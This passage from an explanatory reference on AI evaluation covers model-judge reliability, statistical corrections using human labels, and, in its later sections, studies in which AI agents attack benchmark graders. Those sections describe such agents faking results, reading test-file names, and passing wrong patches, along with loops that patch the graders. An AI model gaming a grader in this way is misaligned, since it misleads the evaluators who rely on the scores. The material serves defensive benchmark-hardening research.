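Batching affected Gandalf much less than it affected RuVerBench's judges. Gandalf's F1 score was 0.862 with about 51 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16 and 0.870 with four. One likely reason is that a Gandalf session has many steps, so the judge can return to the files for each criterion, whereas RuVerBench's judges had to grade the whole batch in one response. A batch size that works for one kind of judge may therefore not work for another.

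### Taking a majority vote

To smooth out a judge's variation between runs, evaluators sometimes take the majority of several verdicts. Whether this helps depends on how likely the judge is to be right about that criterion. If its verdicts are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

| Chance that one verdict is right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
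| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Voting corrects a judge's occasional errors but reinforces errors caused by a misunderstanding that makes it wrong most of the time. On RuVerBench's coding transcripts, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy by 4.3 points, but nine raised it by only 4.0. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points from three votes and lost 3.6 from nine. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, where extra votes made a wrong final verdict more likely. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points.

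Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes. Even three votes triple the cost. For criteria that a judge consistently gets wrong, better instructions or access to missing evidence may help more than extra votes. Different models can also make the same errors.

### RAND's case for a simple prompt

The research organisation RAND tested whether more elaborate grading methods are worth the trouble. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods on four sets of work that experts had already scored:

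- 235 argumentative essays by school students
- 596 responses to harmful requests, scored by how far the model complied
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions
- transcripts of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software

The simplest method was to put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a score. The others involved having a model rewrite the rubric, marking each listed item separately, breaking the rubric into weighted parts, or using software to search for a better prompt. Dev and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the experts' score, expressed as a percentage of the scale.

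The main result is that the single-rubric method cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any other method. The 9-point cut was on the DNA transcripts, compared with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The cuts of 21 to 25 points were on the harmful requests, compared with Prometheus, an older model trained for grading. Both baseline models also used a single rubric, so these figures show the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler method.

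Comparing methods on the same model is a fairer test of simplicity. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

| Work graded | Single rubric | Split into items or parts | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| DNA transcripts | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% | 18.8% |

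Across five models and four sets of work, the single rubric had the lowest or joint-lowest error in 15 of 20 comparisons. Some of the differences are too small to be meaningful, but the large ones on the harmful requests and DNA transcripts support RAND's advice to start with one prompt. But splitting the rubric helped some weaker models. On the biology answers, marking each item separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. The optimised prompts may have done badly because the software tuned them on artificial examples.

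None of RAND's methods included tools, so its study can't show whether they help judges, even though its result seems to conflict with the case for using them. RAND's judges already had the text they needed, and its methods only changed how they processed it. Opening a spreadsheet gives a judge evidence that the text may lack, such as whether a cell contains a formula. The two studies also used different models, and RAND's judges gave scores on a scale rather than marking each criterion as met or unmet.

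The two studies agree that once Gandalf could open the files, extra guidance and data tools brought no clear gain in F1. An evaluator can therefore start with one prompt and the complete evidence, and add guidance or tools only if they reduce errors on work that people have labelled.

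## Correcting a model judge's score with human labels

On the same files, Gandalf marked 66% of the banking criteria as met with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and 56% with GPT-6.1-Sol. Evaluators can correct for such differences if they have enough human labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The correction works well for a single model, but it can worsen a comparison between two models if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's work than on the other's.

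### From the raw score to the true pass rate

Let θ be the share of outputs that are truly acceptable, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a share q1 of the acceptable outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the rest. The share it passes overall, p, is therefore:

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

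For Gandalf on GPT-6.1-Sol, the formula gives (0.56 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.84 − 1), or 65%. For Gemini 3 Flash it gives 66%, the same as the bankers' figure. The formula was bound to work here because the rates came from the same criteria that it corrected. Normally, evaluators estimate the rates from a labelled sample and apply them to outputs that no expert has graded.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), first released in November 2025.

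The grader in this reference's opening example had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It would give these raw scores:

| Truly acceptable | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% |

The score of 62% looked accurate only because false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancel out when about two-thirds of outputs are acceptable. The raw score also understates differences. When the share of acceptable outputs rises 70 points, from 20% to 90%, the raw score rises by only 49.

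The ratio between those two figures, 0.7, equals q0 + q1 − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The correction divides by J, so with a weak judge it also magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

The corrected score depends on three estimates, each from a limited number of outputs. Lee and colleagues combine their uncertainty in one variance:

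variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0) ÷ m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1) ÷ m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, m0 is the number of labelled outputs that experts found unacceptable, and m1 is the number they found acceptable. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the judge from the table passes 62% of 1,000 outputs, and experts label another 200, of which they accept 120. The corrected score is 60%, plus or minus 8.0 points. An evaluator who treated the judge's rates as exact would report plus or minus 4.3 points. If the judge graded a million more outputs, the interval would only shrink to plus or minus 6.8 points, because the labelled sample would still be small.

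The published method also adjusts for small samples. It adds one right and one wrong verdict to the count behind each rate, so a judge that made no mistakes on ten outputs doesn't count as perfect. In simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the judge's errors cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues also shorten the interval by choosing how many labels to spend on each type of output. Evaluators first label a pilot sample, for example ten acceptable and ten unacceptable outputs, and estimate the judge's rates. They then aim for this ratio:

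m0 ÷ m1 = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1)]

When the raw score is 34%, 200 labels should cover about 147 unacceptable outputs and 53 acceptable ones. Most of the outputs are unacceptable, so the score depends mainly on how often the judge wrongly passes them. With unlimited judge verdicts, this split narrows the interval from ±9.1 points to ±7.7.

Evaluators don't know which outputs are acceptable until experts have labelled them. Choosing outputs by the judge's verdict would distort the estimated rates unless the evaluators corrected for that selection. This method is therefore easiest to use with an existing collection of good and bad outputs.

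The labels alone might also give a better estimate of the pass rate. In the example, the experts' 200 verdicts would give an interval of 6.8 points either way, no wider than the corrected score's interval with unlimited judging. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the pass rate directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' results imply that both must exceed about 85% before the correction can improve on a simple average of the labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judges.

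### Two equally good models

Comparing models adds another difficulty, because a judge's error rates can depend on whose work it is grading. In this invented example, models A and B are equally good, but B's bad answers are more persuasive:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 80% | 70% |
| Raw score | 62% | 66% |
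| Corrected with the model's own rates | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 75% | 57% | 63% |

Pooling the labels from both models increases the false gap from 4 points to 6. The shared correction subtracts the same amount from both raw scores and divides both by 0.65, which enlarges the gap caused by the judge's leniency towards B instead of removing it. Collecting more outputs would make matters worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong answer.

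In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested shared calibration on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. A judge saw the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

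The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

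When two models are almost equally accurate, as these were on maths, even a modest error can produce a false winner. Shared calibration produced one here, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler calculates that using Qwen's rates explains 5.4 points of the 7.3-point error in Gemma's own maths score.

The judge was too weak in biology, where its J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so its verdicts on Gemma's reasoning were barely better than chance. Shared calibration put the better model 33 points behind. Separate calibration for each model removed this confident mistake but required twice as many labels and left an interval too wide to be useful.

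A comparison can also look right by luck. On law questions, the same judge gave the models raw scores of 72% and 70%, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Both scores were more than twice the true accuracy, but the errors were almost equal, so the difference between the scores was nearly correct.

Fiedler advises evaluators to estimate J for each model before sharing labels between them, and to report the difference with a confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, shared calibration isn't defensible. If it includes zero, shared calibration may still fail, as it did in maths, where the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02. Evaluators should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately. If the judge's sensitivity is five points higher for one model and its specificity five points lower, J is the same, but a shared correction is still biased.

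The paper also recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected, which method produced them, how many labels it used and whether the models shared those labels. Reports should also explain which sources of randomness the intervals cover. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim rather than searching for a method that gives a more favourable result.

### Prediction-powered inference

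Another approach avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the predictions of any machine-learning system and use a labelled sample to correct their average error. For a model judge, the estimate is:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled outputs

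Suppose the judge passes 62% of the unlabelled outputs. On the labelled sample, it passes 64% and the experts pass 60%. The judge's pass rate on that sample is 4 points higher than the experts', so the corrected estimate is 58%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = experts' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs − judge's pass rate on the labelled outputs)

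Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' pass rate. Software calculates the best λ from the data, and it is larger when the judge's verdicts track the experts' more closely. If the judge is useless, the estimate relies only on the human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions then don't reduce the number of human labels needed, but they don't make the result invalid.

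The table applies each method to the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The true pass rate is 60%, and experts label 200 randomly chosen outputs.

| Method | Interval with 1,000 other outputs judged | Interval with unlimited outputs judged |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.0 points | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points | ±5.2 points |
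| The same, with the best weight | ±5.2 points | ±4.8 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect. In tests on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with fewer than 50 labels for each pair of models, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the correction formula. Even the narrower intervals were too wide to separate closely matched models.

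On Fiedler's maths questions, the weighted version used the same total number of labels as shared calibration and put Gemma 0.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The published error rates imply that Gemma led by roughly 13 points on the labelled questions. Because the judge was so weak, the method relied mostly on those labels, which by chance overstated Gemma's lead.

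### How many labels to collect

With expert labels alone, an interval of 5 points either side of a 60% score requires about 370 labels. Adding a judge's verdicts reduces that number by a fraction roughly equal to the square of their correlation with the experts' verdicts, according to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For the judge in the table, the square is 0.50, so about 185 labels would be enough if the judge graded a very large number of other outputs. A judge with 65% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the number by only about 9%, to nearly 340.

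*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software gives no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. That is the minimum for the method to work at all, and the resulting interval may still be very wide.

When evaluators compare two models, the relevant correlation is between the models' difference in human score and their difference in judge score on each task. A judge that can tell good answers from bad ones may still be poor at telling which of two good answers is better, and it would then save few human labels in a comparison.

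In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this approach on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. They recommend having both systems translate the same texts, since using different texts increased the average variance of prediction-powered estimates by 11% to 167%. Intervals built from one model-based grader's scores alone were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

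High agreement with experts doesn't make raw scores safe for such comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations, for many common agreement measures, the risk of finding a false difference peaked at "almost perfect" agreement. Gao and colleagues found that the standard prediction-powered test could also report false differences too often in small labelled samples. They found that a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences, was more reliable.

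For very small samples, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate less variable. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. Making separate estimates for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

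### Testing a new model

A new model is the likeliest reason to reuse old labels, and also the likeliest to make them misleading. The correction formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference, in its original form, assumes that the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' stays the same. Suppose evaluators have labels only for model A from the earlier example, which the judge scored 2 points too high. They apply those labels to three possible new models:

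| New model | True pass rate | Raw score | Correction formula | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, same error rates | 80% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| No better, but specificity falls to 70% | 60% | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Better, and specificity falls to 70% | 80% | 78% | 83% | 76% |

The correction formula still works when model quality changes, which Lee and colleagues consider its main advantage. It fails when the new model's mistakes are harder for the judge to detect. Prediction-powered inference fails in all three cases because it needs human labels for outputs from the model being scored. Fiedler shows that adapting this method's weight to work with labels for another model's outputs turns the method into the correction formula.

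The judge's rates seem to vary in practice. On Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-5.2's sensitivity at 82% and its specificity at 64% when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at 64% and 50% when it compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. Each pair of estimates comes from fewer than 50 labels, so some of the difference may be chance. Answer length or style can also affect a judge, and a model that has learned to exploit either would lower the judge's specificity further. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups such as short and long answers, but this can't correct for a kind of mistake that no older model made.

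A new model may also be better at the task than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model ranks last.

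Human labels can remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The saving can also shrink as models improve. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity saves 50% of the labels for a model that succeeds 60% of the time, 31% for one that succeeds 90% of the time and 20% for one that succeeds 95%.

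The safest course is therefore to label a random sample of the new model's own outputs, on the same tasks used for the models it will be compared with. Older labels can still help evaluators estimate how many new ones they will need.

Correcting a score with fresh labels still assumes that the experts are right. Experts often disagree, as they did on HealthBench, and they can also all make the same mistake about a new model's work. Suppose two models both succeed 60% of the time. Experts catch every failure by the old model but pass a quarter of the new model's failures because its work looks more polished. They would then pass 60% of the old model's outputs and 70% of the new one's. Either correction would report a 10-point improvement that doesn't exist, and more labels would only narrow the interval around it. The bankers who forgot to check spreadsheets for formulas could have produced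 labels with this kind of bias.

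## Attacking benchmark graders and repairing them

Correcting a score with human labels doesn't fix the grader, so the next agent can wrongly pass in the same way. In 2026, several research teams used one AI agent to attack a benchmark's grader and another to patch it. They found exploitable tasks in every benchmark they attacked. Their patches blocked many of the attacks, but some patches also made graders reject honest solutions.

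### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed reported cases of cheating on benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can interfere with it | Run the grader elsewhere and copy over only the agent's output |
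| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answers | Keep them out of everything the agent can reach |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs the agent's output as code | Treat the output as data and check its format |
| Instructions to the judge | A model judge obeys text that the agent wrote | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the verdict with code |
| Weak text matching | A vague or overlong answer contains the expected text | Require close matches and test the matcher on wrong answers |
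| Gaps in the logic | Some outputs skip the real check, or an error doesn't count as a failure | Send every output through the full check |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader reads its result from something the agent could have written | Recompute the result independently |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | Grant only what the task requires |

The team also turned these classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. One item is to run an agent that gives empty responses, the baseline τ-bench lacked.

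Going through the checklist by hand is slow, and every revision of a benchmark needs another pass. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to direct a coding agent through this work. The agent reads the benchmark's code, maps where a tested model's output reaches the grader, looks for the eight flaws, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without modifying the grader beforehand, and may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

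The researchers ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks such as configuring a server. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks differ too much for one exploit to cover them all.

BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws. The scores are stronger evidence, because they show that an exploit worked, while some of the listed flaws may be harmless on their own. Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and the near-perfect scores came from those that affected the whole benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same environment as the agent's patch, so a patch could change the reported test results for almost any of the 500 problems.

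### What a patch can't repair

Wang and colleagues next had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, which stopped almost all the original exploits from working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Up to three rounds of attacking and patching then brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

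The paper describes these four as benchmarks "without fatal design flaws". The phrase excludes benchmarks where the agent shares an environment, or even a running program, with the grader. A patch can add checks to such a grader, but the agent can interfere with those too, so the designers have to move the grader somewhere the agent can't access.

The line between the two groups is less clear in practice. The researchers picked the four benchmarks after seeing that one round of patching had helped them, and they included SWE-bench Pro even though isolation failure was one of its main flaws. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were not among the four. The result therefore shows what repeated patching can do for benchmarks that respond to it. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The procedure has an attacker and a patcher, but no step that checks whether correct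 work still passes.

### Nearly every task, or one in six?

Zhong, Segal and colleagues report a much lower rate in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026). They audited 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and found 323 (16%) that AI models could pass without doing the work. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they found 13 such tasks out of 89, whereas BenchJack had exploited nearly all 89.

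One reason is that BenchJack has access to all of a benchmark's code, including the grader, so it can write a single exploit against the parts that every task shares. In the audit, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were told to look for shortcuts. They could see only the task and its working environment, so they had to guess what the grader would check. Most of the shortcuts they found were specific to one task. For example, one agent had to write a script that diagnosed disks from raw data, but its script ignored the data and relied on clues in the names of the test files.

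The two studies also counted success differently. BenchJack counts a task as exploitable if a prepared exploit gets a passing score. The audit required a model to find its own way of passing and a model judge to confirm that it had cheated. The judge was needed because a model told to cheat sometimes just does the task. Of 4,848 attempts that passed, the judge classed 75% as cheating. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms.

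The audit's count of exploitable tasks has since changed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released the successful attacks as a dataset and listed 331 exploitable tasks. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 from the same 3,632 successful attacks. That is 22% of the 1,860 distinct tasks, as some of the 1,968 tasks appear in more than one benchmark. All of the increase from 323 to 409 is in Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171.

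Stronger attackers raise the rate further. The last row of this table comes from the October study, in which the newer Claude Opus 5 made three attempts at each task:

| Attacker | Can it read the grader? | What counts as success | Terminal-Bench tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Yes | A prepared exploit gets a passing score | Nearly all of 89 |
| Three models from early 2026 | No | The model passes, and a judge confirms that it cheated | 13 of 89 |
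| Claude Opus 5 | No | The model passes, and a judge confirms that it cheated | 89 of 102 |

The 102 tasks are a different selection, so not all of the increase is due to the attacker. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) held the tasks fixed. On 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a wrong patch that passed the tests in 22.4% of cases. With the same prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the human fix when run. Because the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, anyone publishing one should name the attacker. None of these rates measures how often models cheat without being told to, which can only be measured in ordinary runs.

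Instead of repairing a grader, evaluators could look for cheating in the transcripts. Bercovich and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 as the judge, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest transcripts. It caught 82% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it could see just the commands and their results. An evaluator who relies on transcripts would miss many cheats by agents whose reasoning isn't included.

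### Attack, patch, solve

To repair graders automatically, Zhong and colleagues developed what they call the hacker-fixer loop. It uses three AI agents in turn:

1. The hacker tries to pass the task without doing it. It gets up to three attempts.
2. The fixer studies a successful attack and changes the grader or the task's environment to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the new grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

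The loop then starts again with the patched grader. It ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Repetition matters because a task can have several independent weaknesses. In one task that required a virtual display, agents found three unrelated ways to fake it, and blocking one would have left the other two.

The researchers wanted to know whether today's models can protect a benchmark against stronger ones, so they used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. They gave it two advantages. The hacker could read the grader's code for most of the run, and fixers working on different tasks could share patches. The final tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that couldn't see the grader's code.

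The researchers tried the loop on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and on KernelBench, where the task is to write programs that run faster on graphics chips. KernelBench's grader checks that a program's output is correct and measures its speed. For the known attacks in the table, the researchers described strategies from public reports to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the unaided attacks, the model had to come up with its own strategies.

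| Share that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76.1% | 65.2% |

The KernelBench results come from a single task, but all the tasks in that set share one grader, so a patch made for one task protects the rest. The final grader for the tested task combined patches from 13 other tasks. Terminal-Bench has separate tests for each task, so fewer patches carry over to other tasks.

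The known attacks on Terminal-Bench were also harder to anticipate. People devised all eight, and the attacks tamper with software that the grader depends on, which the models in the loop rarely tried. After hardening, 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of the eight. The loop protects much better against attacks that models devise themselves.

The loop can't fix some tasks. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the test environment, this looks the same as simply deleting the file. As with the refund to an impostor, checking the final state isn't enough.

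### What hardening costs honest solutions

On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2% under the new graders, a loss of about one in seven passes. Zhong and colleagues treat the lost passes as legitimate solutions. Some may instead contain honest mistakes that the old tests missed, so the fall is an upper estimate of how many more correct solutions the new graders reject.

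One task asked agents to debug a program that fits a statistical model. Attackers had faked the signal that the program was working, so the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The test blocked the fake signal but also rejected honest agents that had added regularisation, a standard technique that changes those calculations. Blocking a shortcut usually means requiring more evidence of real work, and each new requirement rests on an assumption about how real work is done.

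The researchers also ran the loop without one of its advantages at a time. The figures for this comparison pool several runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version of the loop | Unaided attacks that passed | Known attacks that passed | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Shared patches, but the hacker can't read the grader | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |
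| The hacker reads the grader, but no shared patches | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Both | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |

The full version blocked the most attacks but also the most honest work. An evaluator might prefer the version in the second row, which halved unaided attacks with little harm to honest agents. But that version may have made known attacks slightly easier. Its hacker couldn't read the grader and never tried attacks of that kind, and the resulting patches added code that those attacks could exploit.

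The solver is supposed to prevent false rejections, but it makes only one attempt per patch. If each of ten patches made the grader reject another 1.5% of good solutions, the grader would end up rejecting about 14% of them, close to the loss on Terminal-Bench. Yet a single honest attempt would expose any one of those patches only 1.5% of the time.

A reference solution is an even weaker safeguard, because running it again tests the same approach every time. In the KernelBench experiment, the researchers used the reference solution in place of the solver to save time. While blocking attacks, the fixer also blocked a standard function for compiling custom code. The task's instructions show this function as the usual way to submit a solution, but the reference solution doesn't use it and so kept passing. The final grader let through no attacks, but it also rejected every honest solution by Gemini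 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

An attack rate of 0% means little without the share of honest attempts that pass, because a grader that rejects everything also has a rate of 0%. The researchers showed the fixer one of the rejected solutions, and it relaxed two checks. Honest attempts then passed 98% of the time for Gemini and 92% for Claude, while known attacks stayed at 0%. The KernelBench figures in the earlier table include this extra repair.

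Reference solutions are still worth running against a repaired grader, because they catch the worst repairs with little effort. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of the tests rejected the human-written reference solution. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose designers attacked their own graders during development and tried each new check on both the attack and the reference solutions.

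### A separate sandbox and stronger attackers

The October study by Zeng and colleagues changes the order of the repairs. Before any attacks, software moves the grader into its own sandbox, an isolated environment that the agent can't touch, and copies over only the files that need grading. The loop then runs for up to 15 rounds, and each patch has to get through three checks:

- A model reviews the patch and rejects it if it changes what the task requires.
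- The new grader has to accept every known legitimate solution in a stored collection.
- A fresh solver, with no hints, has to pass the task.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, hardened 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked them. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker on the original tasks:

| Share of attempts that passed | Original | Grader in its own sandbox | After the loop |
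|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attacks | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Known attacks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks by a model that can read the grader | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The sandbox accounted for most of the protection against known attacks. When the researchers ran the loop without it, 82.0% of known attacks still succeeded after the final round. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that patches can't make up for an agent and a grader sharing an environment.

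Hardening was much less effective against an attacker that could read the grader. Terminal-Bench publishes its graders, so an agent that finds the code online or remembers it from training could have a similar advantage. So the 63.1% may be a better guide to the remaining risk on a public benchmark than the 12.1%.

After hardening, honest attempts by Opus 5 passed 1.9 percentage points less often, and those by GPT-5.6 Sol passed 2 points more often. With 306 attempts per model, both changes could be due to chance. Hardening seems to reject far less good work than it did in June, but the comparison isn't direct, because the researchers kept only tasks that Luna could solve and for which they had legitimate solutions to replay. Hardening still rejects some good work on tasks from another collection, SETA. On 155 automatically generated tasks from that collection, the pass rate for honest attempts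 fell from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The three checks on patches clearly helped. Without any of them, only 71.2% of honest attempts by Opus 5 passed on Terminal-Bench. How much each one contributed is less clear. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver wrote a program that needed a file the patch no longer sent to the grader. The loop discarded the patch and the fixer added the file. Yet when the researchers removed only the fresh solver, honest attempts passed at almost the same rate as before (91.5%), probably because the other two checks caught most of the bad patches.

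Repeated rounds of repair also worked better than a single large one. When the fixer wrote one patch for up to 15 attacks at once, under the same three checks, 83.3% of attacks by a model that could read the grader still succeeded, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The single repair cost about 24 cents per task in model fees, and the full loop cost about $1.45. On KernelBench, the loop cost $4.42 per task. These figures exclude the cost of some of the judging and review.

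Manual repair takes far more work. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks for a second version. Afterwards, a simple attack still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1: when repairs raise scores

Hardening mostly removes false acceptances, but Terminal-Bench's maintainers also had to deal with false rejections. Users soon reported dozens of defects in version 2.0, even though it had gone through human review and attacks before its release. In May 2026 the maintainers released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that most of the agents it compared scored higher on the new version, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gaining the most, 12.1 points.

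*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for 19 agents. On the average trend, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the new one. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version. The ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, but some agents moved by up to three places. Comparisons between closely matched agents can therefore depend on which version is used.

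The 28 tasks had three kinds of defect, and some had more than one:

- In 57% of them, the tests didn't match the instructions. One grader required a database file to stay exactly as it was, which the instructions never mentioned, so the maintainers added the rule.
- In 43%, outside software or web content had changed since the release.
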